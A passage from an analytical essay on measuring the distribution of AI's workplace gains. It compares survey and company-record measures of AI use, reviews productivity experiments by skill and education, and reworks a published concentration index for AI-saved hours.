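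Rates of use for individual tasks were lower, with a high of 61.3 percent for reading documents to gather technical information. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks had rates above 50 percent. So in the occupations that use AI most, people use it for different parts of the job.

The survey's respondents are volunteers from an online panel. They may use AI more than other people in the same job, and weighting can't fully correct for that. The researchers also published rates for occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. And workers can't report AI use they don't notice, such as when a program answers customers before an employee sees their messages.

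### How well exposure predicts use

Bick and colleagues compared their results with six exposure scores. The best, by Felten and colleagues, explained 53 percent of the variation in use between occupations. The three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score explained 5, 40 and 50 percent, and the version that assumes the most capable AI explained the most. A score from 2018, built for an earlier generation of machine learning, explained less than 1 percent.

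*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) also found more use in more exposed occupations in South Korea, where 51.8 percent of workers use generative AI for work. But *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that use varies widely even among occupations with similar exposure.

Bick and colleagues predicted each occupation's rate of use from the best-performing version of Eloundou and colleagues' measure. Some of the largest errors are in low-paid office jobs, so they matter for estimating AI use by income.

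| Occupation | Predicted use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Information security analysts | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

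If a town had equal numbers of receptionists and information security analysts, and every AI user gained $10 a week, receptionists would receive 49 percent of the total gain based on predicted use but 8 percent based on reported use.

Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold back use in clerical jobs, and that workers with more freedom find uses the scores didn't capture. Their data don't test these explanations directly. The figure for construction equipment operators is so surprising that I'd want a larger sample before relying on it.

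Even a perfectly accurate score for each occupation would be a poor guide to which individuals use AI, because occupation explains only about 18 percent of the variation in use among workers. When Bick and colleagues looked at single tasks, the task explained 11 percent of the variation in use. Adding age, education, race and sex raised this to 13 percent, and accounting for each worker's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44 percent.

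One reason may be that people learn on one task and carry the skill to others. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Early users may be keener on AI, so the researchers also compared people whose other tasks were more or less suited to it. They estimated that a 10-point rise in AI use for a worker's other tasks raises the chance that the worker uses it for a given task by 5 to 7 points. This estimate assumes that keen users don't choose jobs with more tasks suited to AI within the same broad occupation. Whatever the cause, assigning everyone in an occupation the same gain makes the gains look more evenly spread than they are.

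### Why company records favour generic tasks

OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies of their own products. OpenAI's, by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), uses a model to classify individual ChatGPT messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) uses whole Copilot conversations and separates the user's goal from what the AI does. If a café owner asks how to fix a coffee machine, the owner's goal is to repair equipment, and the AI gives instructions. The study found AI most applicable to computer, sales and administrative occupations, although Bick and colleagues found that few receptionists use AI. Its applicability scores had a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

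Bick and colleagues compared their survey with all three companies' records across 332 work activities. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match. The survey's correlation was 0.34 with Claude's records, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The companies' records also matched each other poorly, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38. Timing may explain part of the mismatch, since the Claude data was released in March 2025 and the ChatGPT data in February 2026.

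A larger problem is that O*NET tasks often describe the purpose of the work, while a conversation shows only the activity. When an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the matching O*NET task is researching topics in their area of expertise. A model that sees only the conversation may label it "analyze data to identify trends", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Models therefore assign conversations from many occupations to the same generic tasks. The ten most common activities made up 46 percent of use in Claude's records, 53 percent in ChatGPT's and 61 percent in Copilot's, but only 22 percent in the survey.

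Even with perfect classification, a task's share of conversations wouldn't show how many workers use AI for it. The number of conversations about a task is proportional to

ω × a × n,

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of conversations each use takes. Suppose half of workers use AI for each of two tasks. One makes up 10 percent of work and takes one conversation, while the other makes up 5 percent and takes six. The second task will have three times as many conversations, although the rate of use is the same.

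Wage studies based on these records are subject to the same errors. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that occupations with 1 percent more Claude use had 0.5 percent higher hourly wages, after allowing for differences in workers and jobs. When they separated the two kinds of use, automation was associated with lower wages and augmentation with higher wages. They describe these results as effects of AI, but the results are correlations, and well-paid occupations already had high wages before Claude existed. Occupations with a lot of one kind of use also tend to have a lot of the other, so it is hard to separate their relationships with wages.

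### One task, and which source to use

Editing documents shows how differently the sources can treat the same task. Under Eloundou and colleagues' test, editing would almost certainly count as exposed, since a language model can correct a long document in seconds. The other sources give these figures, all from Bick and colleagues:

| Measure for "edit written materials or documents" | Result |
|---|---|
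| Share of ChatGPT use | 15.1% |
| Share of Claude use | 3.7% |
| Share of Copilot use | 1.6% |
| Share of AI-assisted tasks in the survey | 0.1% |
| Workers with this task who use AI for it | 45.1% |

The survey's 0.1 percent is low because only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report. ChatGPT's 15.1 percent is probably a better measure of how often people ask AI to edit, but it doesn't reliably show their occupations. If a nurse asks ChatGPT to tidy up a letter, the request can be classified as an editor's work. The survey may miss this use if it doesn't fit one of the nurse's ten listed tasks, but it will still count the nurse as a user if she says she uses AI for her job.

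An analyst should therefore start with a survey like Bick and colleagues' to find which occupations use AI. Company records are better for studying what people ask for, how much they delegate and how both change over time. They can also show automated business use that workers never see. Grouping activities broadly helps, since the survey's correlation with both ChatGPT's and Claude's records rises to 0.54 with 37 categories instead of 332. Exposure scores are most useful for studying what AI could change in future, including for people who don't use it, which is why researchers use them to look for job losses.

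An analyst can also combine the sources, using a survey to count the users in each occupation and company records to identify the kinds of help they receive. The IMF's indices of AI gains instead use Claude records to distribute use across occupations, so a shop worker's use of Claude to write code can still count as a gain for software developers.

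## Estimating how much each user gains

Two people who use AI equally often can gain very different amounts from it. Researchers can't observe what a user would have achieved without AI, so they either compare users with other people or ask users to guess.

### How researchers make the comparison

In a randomised experiment, researchers give AI to some participants by lottery and compare their work with that of the rest, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The weakness is that the researchers choose the task, which is usually short and suits a chatbot. To estimate the gain for a whole job, an analyst has to scale the result down. If AI cuts the time a worker spends on reports by 25 percent, and reports take ten hours of a 40-hour week, the worker saves 2.5 hours, or about 6 percent of the week.

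Other researchers use staged roll-outs, in which a company gives a tool to some teams before others. Suppose a team with the tool goes from resolving 2.0 enquiries an hour to 2.5, while a team still waiting for it goes from 2.0 to 2.2. The researcher attributes the extra 0.3 to the tool, assuming that both teams would otherwise have improved equally. If managers gave the tool first to the team they expected to improve most, the estimate is too high. Roll-outs let researchers measure real work over months, but only among people one company chose to hire.

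Surveys can cover the whole workforce and record incomes, but they rely on workers' own estimates of the time they save. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports a November 2024 survey that asked AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without AI. About a fifth of those who had used AI that week said four or more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers to a similar question. A quarter of the workers who had used AI in the past week said it saved them less than an hour, 31 percent said one to two hours, 15 percent said three to four, and another 15 percent gave a higher figure.

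Such guesses are easy to get wrong. A worker may remember the report that AI drafted in a minute and forget the half hour spent correcting it. Even accurate guesses can overstate the gain from things people wouldn't have done without AI. A shopkeeper who builds a website with an assistant might truthfully say it would have taken her 40 hours alone. But if she wouldn't have spent 40 hours on it, the website is worth less to her than 40 hours of her time.

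Who runs the survey matters too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports on OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers at 100 companies, which found an average saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day, or roughly three to five hours a week. In the Census Bureau's survey, more than half of AI users reported saving two hours a week or less. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a few very large savings can pull an average well above the typical answer. But OpenAI sells the product and surveyed a much narrower group.

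Using AI for a task doesn't always save time. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, workers reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 percent of those where it did most or all.

### Early experiments: larger gains for weaker performers

The best-known early studies found that AI helped weaker or less experienced workers most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise four of them:

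| Participants | Average gain | Gain by skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30–34% for novice or lower-skilled agents, little for the most experienced |
| 444 professionals doing writing tasks | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, with less time needed | Larger for people who wrote worse at the start |
| 758 management consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Quality up 43% for weaker performers and 17% for the top half |
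| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Larger for less experienced developers |

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If writing scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.45 standard deviations lifts an average writer above about two-thirds of the others.

The support study was a roll-out, and the other three were experiments. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, point out that the support tool was trained on successful agents' conversations, so novices could learn those agents' methods from it. The best agents had less to learn from it. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, notes that the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little.

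Percentages make the levelling look stronger than it is, because weaker performers start from a lower base. If the weaker consultants scored 4 out of 10 without AI and the stronger ones 6, gains of 43 and 17 percent would be 1.7 and 1.0 points. The weaker consultants would still gain more, but the ratio would be 1.7 in points, compared with 2.5 in percentages. Incidence analysis adds up amounts, so it needs gains measured in points, hours or money.

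The consultants' gains also came from tasks that AI could do well. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

These studies are now mostly useful as history. The support tool dates from before ChatGPT, and the writing and consulting results first appeared in 2023. All four studies also compared people in similar jobs, who tend to have similar schooling, so the results can't show how AI affects the gap between more and less educated people.

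### Education gaps, with the AI and without it

To study that gap, Cruces and colleagues ran an online experiment outside any company. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any university or other post-school course. The more educated group had completed more than half of one.

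Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance store. They had to find the cause in an attached report and reply with a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The scores below are in standard deviations, with the less educated group's average without AI set at zero.

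| Group | Score without AI | Score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | |

AI closed about 75 percent of the gap between the more and less educated participants, and the less educated participants with AI did much better than the more educated ones without it. A language model graded the answers and could have favoured text written by another model. But two students graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated with the model's at above 0.9.

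AI narrowed the gap between the less educated and more educated groups only in the quality of their answers. It cut the time taken by about 9 percent for the less educated group and 15 percent for the more educated group, a difference that could be due to chance. Surveying these participants only about time saved would not have revealed the narrowing.

The gains in the table come from having access to the assistant, which some participants never used. In the less educated group, 81 percent of those with access used it, while an estimated 11 percent of those without access used AI anyway. If access matters only because it leads to use, the gain from using AI is

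gain from access ÷ difference in rates of use = 1.242 / (0.81 − 0.11) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations.

The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the more educated group. An analyst who multiplies the gain by the share of people who use AI should start from these larger figures to avoid counting non-use twice.

Right after the task, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem again and answer two questions about the material. Less educated participants who had been given the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The more educated group's gain was 0.07, which could be due to chance. Having had the assistant therefore didn't lower scores on average, but among people who'd had it, the gap between the more and less educated was 0.20, compared with 0.14 while they still had it.

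Effort seems to have made a large difference. Of the participants who asked the assistant for the most help, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.73 in the follow-up, while those who hurried scored 0.07, although both groups had handed in equally good answers. The researchers didn't assign people to work slowly or quickly, so more diligent people may simply have done better. The follow-up came immediately and covered the same problem, so it doesn't measure whether people gain or lose skills over months of use.

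Differences in how the two groups used the assistant may explain why some of the gap remained. In the chat logs, both groups averaged almost three messages and asked for help with about 61 percent of the task's parts. But the more educated participants gave more detailed instructions, while the less educated ones were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text straight into their answer.

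### Experiments that found no levelling

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, found no such narrowing in Britain. In July 2023 they had 1,041 people rewrite a hostile email, assess two essays on a universal basic income and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Each task was scored out of five, and the encouraged group scored 0.8, 0.4 and 1.4 points higher on the three tasks, respectively.

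People with and without a degree gained about the same from ChatGPT, and so did professionals and other workers. Gains differed more by age. Without ChatGPT, people aged 35 or under did little or no better than those over 50, but with it they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher.

The choice of participants may explain much of the contrast with Argentina. All of the British participants already had ChatGPT accounts. When the polling company YouGov recruited them in spring 2023, only 5,350 of the 34,211 people it asked had an account. People without degrees who had signed up that early were probably unusual. Even without help, they did nearly as well as graduates on two of the three tasks, so there was little gap for AI to close. The sample was also small for comparing the gains of two groups, so the study could have missed moderate levelling.

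In an experiment in Kenya, AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly chose some of 640 entrepreneurs to receive AI-generated advice. Their businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. On average, the advice had no significant effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by just over 15 percent, while those who were doing badly did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

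This result is more useful for incidence analysis than a test score, because a small business's profit is usually its owner's income. It also shows that a user's gain can be negative, which a survey question about hours saved doesn't allow for.

Dang and Nguyen argue that AI widens gaps when users have to judge its output themselves, because weaker users are less able to spot bad advice. In their study, a tutor at a British university checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides for half of a first-year economics course before students received them. Exam marks on that half rose by 2.3 points out of 50, relative to the other half and the previous year, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. This result fits their argument but doesn't fully test it, since no group received unchecked materials. Some students may also have moved revision time from the other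 half.

### Why the effect can reverse as AI improves

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten recent studies of AI and output. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers, and three found that AI widened it. Benzell and Myers use a simple model to show how the same technology can do both.

In the model, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is

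√(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2).

AI can do task 1, and a worker hands the task over only if the AI is better at it. Suppose a strong worker has skills of 16 at task 1 and 9 at task 2, while a weak worker has 4 at both. As the AI improves, their output changes as follows:

| AI's skill at task 1 | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 12 | 8 |
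| 9 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 64 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

At first only the weak worker gains from the AI, and the gap between the two workers shrinks. Once the AI is better than both, they both use it, and the strong worker's advantage at task 2 matters more because it multiplies a larger number. An experiment run when the AI's skill was 9 would correctly find that the AI narrows the gap, but would be a poor guide to what happens when it reaches 100.

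Inequality in the model means the difference between the strong worker's output and the weak worker's. In this example, that difference rises again, but the ratio of the strong worker's output to the weak worker's falls from 3 to 1.5 and then stays there.

The gap can also widen from the start. Take an estate agent who sells brilliantly but writes poor listings, and a less successful colleague who writes decent listings but sells badly. An AI that writes listings helps the more successful agent first. The effect depends on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the other. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the maths and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on the SAT, a college entrance exam. If skills at office tasks are similarly correlated, that would help explain why most early experiments found levelling.

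A company's own trial may still produce a different result from a study of the whole economy. If a company hires people who are about equally productive overall, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at another.

In their 2026 version, Benzell and Myers conclude that inequality falls and then rises in many of the cases they studied. They assume that workers know when the AI is better than they are, but the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs apparently didn't. In the model, the gap would disappear if AI outdid everyone at every task, because no one's own skill would then affect output.

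Software development may offer an example of the reversal. In the experiments with 4,867 developers, less experienced people gained more. But Cruces and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would run the same experiment with successive models. Until then, it is risky to assume that results from GPT-4.1 in 2025 hold for the agents of late 2026.

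### Why better-paid jobs can still gain more

As Manning warned, levelling within jobs doesn't rule out wider gaps between them. Lichtinger explains that the experiments give everyone the same task, while in real workplaces a new lawyer drafts memos and a partner manages clients, and people in many other jobs do little that AI can help with. For any group,

average gain per person = share who use AI × average gain per user.

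Suppose AI saves three hours a week for each care worker who uses it and two hours for each lawyer who does. If 20 percent of care workers and 80 percent of lawyers use it, the average weekly saving, counting non-users, is 0.6 hours per care worker and 1.6 hours per lawyer. Lawyers gain more on average, even though each lawyer who uses AI gains less than each care worker who does.

A Northeastern University survey provides real data for trying this split. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, between June 21 and August 11, 2026. They defined a user as someone who uses AI for work at least once a month, and asked users how much time AI saved them.

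| Education | Use AI at least monthly | Save at least an hour a week | Share of users who save an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 74% | 59% | 80% |
| High school | 30% | 20% | 67% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. The gap between the groups in the share saving an hour is 59 − 20, or 39 percentage points. To see how much of it comes from unequal use, an analyst can hold the success rate among users fixed and let only use differ. There are two ways to do this:

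- At the high school graduates' success rate, the difference in use is worth (74 − 30) × 0.67, or about 29 points, which is 75 percent of the gap.
- At the graduate-degree holders' rate, it is worth (74 − 30) × 0.80, or about 35 points, which is 90 percent of the gap.

Unequal use explains roughly 75 to 90 percent of the gap, depending on the version, and neither version is more correct. Rounding in the published percentages could move the lower figure by about seven points either way.

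Getting everyone to use AI would not necessarily close 75 to 90 percent of the gap, because the high school graduates who already use it are probably those whose jobs suit it best. A hospital porter who started using it might save no time. The split also counts a person who saves one hour the same as one who saves fifteen. If graduate-degree holders more often save many hours, differences in gain per user matter more for total hours than these figures suggest.

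Unequal use explains less of the gap when gain is measured differently. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey 2026) reports Census figures on Americans who have used AI. Of those with household incomes above $150,000, 53 percent say it makes them more productive, compared with 30 percent of those below $25,000. Use was 77 percent in the higher-income group and 42 percent in the lower-income group. By the same calculation, unequal use accounts for only about 37 to 66 percent of the gap. But these figures include people without jobs, who are more common in the poorest households and may have little reason to call themselves more productive. The Census Bureau also measured use by household. The Northeastern survey is therefore better suited to measuring gains at work.

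### A few workers save most of the hours

In the Northeastern survey, 33 percent of all workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more. Half of all the hours saved went to 8 percent of workers, so the average saving in that group was 11.5 times the average among everyone else ((50 / 8) ÷ (50 / 92)).

These gains are more common in better-off households. In households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54 percent of workers saved an hour a week, compared with 19 percent in households with incomes under $50,000. By industry, the shares were 74 percent in information and technology, 26 percent in health care and social assistance, and 20 percent in hospitality and service work. Thirty-eight percent of men saved an hour, compared with 27 percent of women.

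Training is also linked to larger gains. Among users whose employer had formally trained them, 83 percent saved an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of other users. Employers may train the people whose work suits AI best, so the difference isn't necessarily an effect of the training.

Estimates of total hours saved are less certain than estimates of the share of people who save time, because a few extreme answers can change the total a lot. Suppose 100 workers together save 150 hours a week, and one of them, who saves nothing, enters 30 hours by mistake. The total rises by a fifth, while the share of workers who save at least an hour rises by only one percentage point.

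The sample adds further uncertainty. Respondents came from an online pool of volunteers, with quotas for race, age and gender, and Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers by those characteristics, education and type of area. Such samples miss people who are rarely online. These people are probably more common among high school graduates, so the true gap in use may be wider than 44 points. The overall rate of use at work, 45 percent, matches what Bick and colleagues found in May 2026, but they also surveyed online volunteers.

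The hours also belong to the worker only at first, since employers may expect more work in return.

### What Claude users report

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) seems to show a different pattern, in which gains were largest in the occupations with the highest and lowest typical wages. Anthropic collected written answers from 80,508 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. It then had Claude infer each person's occupation and rate how much more productive AI had made them, from 1 (less productive) to 7 (a transformation). The average rating was 5.1.

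The high ratings from low-paid workers don't mean that AI helps such workers as a group, or even that it helps them in their jobs. Some were using Claude for other things, such as a delivery driver who was starting an online shop and a landscaper who was building a music app. Among people who described a gain, 48 percent said they could do new things, the most common answer, while 40 percent mentioned speed. New abilities may be valuable, but hours saved are a poor measure of them, as with the shopkeeper's website.

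A larger problem is that everyone in the survey had chosen Claude, kept using it and agreed to answer questions about it, while people who found it useless had mostly stopped using it. This selection is probably strongest in low-paid occupations, where few people use Claude and those who do are likely to have an unusual reason. The survey also covered only personal accounts, and 42 percent of respondents gave no clear sign of whether AI had made them more productive.

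Differences in rates of use can outweigh the U-shape. In the spring 2026 Ipsos survey, about 5 percent of adults in households with $100,000 or more used Claude each week, compared with just under 1 percent of those in households with less than $50,000. Even if each user in the poorer group gained twice as much as each user in the richer group, the average gain across all adults, including non-users, would be less than half as large in the poorer group.

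## Valuing the gains and measuring how concentrated they are

To compare what better-paid and worse-paid people gain from AI across an economy, an analyst has to value the hours saved and then measure how concentrated that value is among the better paid. In their IMF paper of July 2026, Fan and Nguyen estimate how many hours AI saves in each occupation, value those hours at local wages, and calculate an index of concentration for each country. The approach is sound, but the published index contains an error that changes the results, and several inputs are much less certain than they appear from the headline figures.

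### The concentration curve and index

To draw a *concentration curve*, an analyst ranks people from poorest to richest, then plots the cumulative share of people on the horizontal axis and their cumulative share of a benefit on the vertical axis. If everyone receives the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal. It lies below the diagonal if richer people receive more than an equal share, and above it if poorer people do.

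The *concentration index* is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, counted as positive where the curve lies below the diagonal. In the 1970s, the economist Nanak Kakwani used it to study taxes, and Adam Wagstaff and colleagues applied it to health in 1991. A World Bank guide calculates it for deaths of young children in India between 1982 and 1992. The poorest group had 23 percent of births and 30 percent of deaths, while the richest had 15 percent of births and 7 percent of deaths. The index was −0.17, negative because deaths were more common among the poor.

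For data that come in groups, the formula is

C = 2 × Σ g × (R − ½),

where g is a group's share of the benefit and R is its midpoint rank, meaning the share of people in poorer groups plus half of the group's own share. Groups in the lower half of the ranking pull the index down and groups in the upper half push it up.

Fan and Nguyen illustrate the index with three occupations that each employ a third of workers. Food service, the lowest-paid, gets 10 percent of the hours saved, administration gets 20 percent and software gets 70 percent. The midpoint ranks are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so

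C = 2 × (0.10 × −1/3 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.70 × 1/3) = 0.4.

Under a rule of thumb in the World Bank guide, multiplying the index by 75 gives the percentage of the benefit that would have to move from the richer half to the poorer half to bring the index to zero, if the transfers followed a straight-line pattern. For an index of 0.4, that is 30 percent.

Doubling everyone's gain leaves the index unchanged, so it measures how a benefit is shared, not how large it is. Giving everyone the same extra amount lowers it. The index can also be zero for a very unevenly shared benefit if the curve runs below the diagonal in one place and above it in another. It only works properly for amounts of zero or more. If some people lose, the index can go above 1 or below −1, and if gains and losses cancel exactly, it is undefined. An analyst who wants to include job losses therefore has to report gains and losses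 by group instead of relying on the index.

### From conversations to $2.7 trillion

Fan and Nguyen call their measure of value the *labour cost equivalent*, which is roughly what employers would pay people to work the hours that AI saves. For each task in each country, they calculate

annual value = conversations per week × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage × 52,

and then add up all the tasks and countries. The wage is the average for one of nine broad occupation groups in that country.

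Their worked example is modifying existing software, using conversations from February 2026:

1. The task accounts for 41,586 of 972,636 classified conversations with Claude, or 4.276 percent.
2. People are assumed to have 800 million conversations a week with all AI assistants, so about 34.2 million are about this task.
3. Each conversation saves 3.24 hours, which makes 110.8 million hours a week.
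4. At $50.89 an hour, the hours are worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

The example applies an American wage to conversations worldwide. The full calculation uses each country's own wages and comes to $2.7 trillion a year for 86 countries, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96 percent of the total.

The least reliable input is the 800 million conversations a week. Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers, so Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate that 18.9 million people use Claude's website each month. They assume that half of them use it on any given day and have three conversations each, which gives about 200 million conversations a week. They then divide by 25 percent, their estimate of Claude's share of professional AI use, to get 800 million.

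The total would be $1.6 trillion with 150 million Claude conversations and a 35 percent share, and $6.1 trillion with 250 million and a 15 percent share. In the appendix that gives this range, the central estimate is $2.9 trillion, not the headline figure of $2.7 trillion. Scaling the headline figure in the same way gives a range of about $1.4 to $5.6 trillion.

Even that range may be too narrow. Fan and Nguyen cite 30 to 50 percent as the typical share of monthly users who are active each day, and they assume 50 percent. At 30 percent, Claude would have about 119 million conversations a week, fewer than in their most conservative scenario.

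The 25 percent share also doesn't match the data well. It is based on Claude's position in the business market, but the conversations come from consumer accounts, and Claude gets only 3 to 4 percent of web traffic to AI chatbots. Dividing by 4 percent instead would raise the total to about $17 trillion, more than a fifth of the countries' GDP. That figure is not credible, which suggests that the average conversation with other assistants saves much less time than the method assumes, or that the estimated savings for Claude are too high.

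### How reliable the saved hours are

The hours saved are Claude's own estimates, and Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sets out the method. Anthropic tested it on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Claude's estimates correlated at 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is a good result, since Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. But Anthropic tested only software work, and Claude tended to overestimate the time needed, especially for short tasks.

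The estimates also leave out the time users spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation. The median estimated saving was 84 percent, while the randomised trials that Anthropic cites found savings of at most 56 percent and, in one case, a loss of time. Those trials mostly tested older models, so some of the difference may be real progress. Still, a 56 percent saving on the software task would be 2.0 hours instead of 3.24.

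Another source of error is work that people wouldn't have done without AI, like the shopkeeper's website. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives an idea of how large this error is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated that the staff finished their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI.

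METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and judged that 3.5 of them, which accounted for 47 percent of the estimated time, wouldn't have been done without AI. Staff also specialise in their own projects, so they would have needed less time than a typical engineer.

Fan and Nguyen count every conversation at its full estimated saving, including those in which Claude failed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after examining how often Claude succeeds. Claude fails more often at complex tasks, which also offer the largest savings. Those tasks tend to belong to better-paid occupations, so allowing for failure would probably reduce both the total savings and their measured concentration.

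Many of the hours saved aren't working hours. Fan and Nguyen's latest data come from a week in February 2026 when Anthropic classified only 46 percent of conversations as work. Yet Fan and Nguyen matched 93 percent of conversations to an occupational task and valued the time saved at that occupation's wage. So at least half of the conversations behind the $2.7 trillion were personal use or coursework. If these saved as much time as the others, the working hours would be worth only about $1.3 trillion.

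Fan and Nguyen tested how much the time estimates matter by using the most pessimistic and then the most optimistic end of every task's confidence interval. The total stayed between $2.5 and $2.9 trillion, and no country's concentration index moved by more than half a percentage point. But these intervals reflect only chance variation, so they are narrow for tasks with many conversations and would be just as narrow if Claude overestimated every saving by half.

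On the other hand, the $2.7 trillion total excludes business software that connects to Claude directly, which Fan and Nguyen value at another $1.14 trillion a year using similar assumptions. The total is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### The American figures, reworked

The concentration index doesn't depend on the total, so it avoids the problem of the 800 million conversations. Fan and Nguyen publish all the figures needed to calculate it for the United States. The last two columns of the table are added, and g is each group's share of the hours saved in February 2026.

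| Occupation group | Average wage | Share of jobs | g | R | g × (R − ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary occupations | $41,263 | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.053 | −0.0004 |
| Service and sales | $42,904 | 14.6% | 4.1% | 0.178 | −0.0132 |
| Skilled agriculture | $43,895 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.253 | −0.0005 |
| Clerical support | $50,395 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 0.297 | −0.0110 |
| Plant and machine operators | $53,990 | 5.7% | 0.6% | 0.367 | −0.0008 |
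| Craft and trade | $60,973 | 8.2% | 0.3% | 0.436 | −0.0002 |
| Technicians | $74,870 | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.564 | 0.0000 |
| Professionals | $98,047 | 23.2% | 83.6% | 0.767 | 0.2232 |
| Managers | $119,441 | 11.7% | 5.7% | 0.942 | 0.0252 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **100%** | | **0.2223** |

The index is twice the total, or 0.44. By the World Bank's rule of thumb, about a third of the saved hours would have to move from the better-paid half of workers to the other half to bring it to zero.

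Fan and Nguyen report 0.49. Their printed formula is

(2/μ) × Σ g × (R − ½) × e, with μ = Σ g × e,

where e is a group's share of jobs. This would be correct if g were the average gain *per worker* in each group, because multiplying by the group's size would then give its total gain. But they define g as the group's share of all hours saved, which already reflects its size. The formula therefore counts size twice and gives large groups too much weight. Applying it to the table does produce 0.49, so the error is in the published results and not just in the way the formula is printed.

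If every group's share of the gains equals its share of jobs, the index should be zero. The standard formula gives zero, but the printed one gives 0.11 for the United States, because two of the largest American groups, professionals and technicians, are in the upper half of the ranking. Fan and Nguyen's example with three occupations doesn't reveal the problem, because multiplying every group by the same one-third makes no difference.

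In a country where most workers are in low-paid groups, the error has the opposite sign. If farmers are 60 percent of workers, service workers 30 percent and professionals 10 percent, in ascending order of pay, the printed formula gives −0.20 for exactly proportional gains. The error therefore also distorts comparisons between countries, and subtracting a fixed amount from every country's index wouldn't correct them.

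On the table's figures, AI's gains go mostly to professionals rather than to managers, the best-paid group, a pattern the index can't show. The worst-paid 65 percent of workers get 11 percent of the hours saved, but the worst-paid 88 percent get 94 percent. The curve lies far below the diagonal for most of its length, then crosses above it near the top because managers get only about half of their proportional share.

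### Technicians, managers and misplaced hours

Technicians appear to gain nothing only because matching the occupation codes puts their AI use in the professional group. Fan and Nguyen describe the resulting bias as slight.

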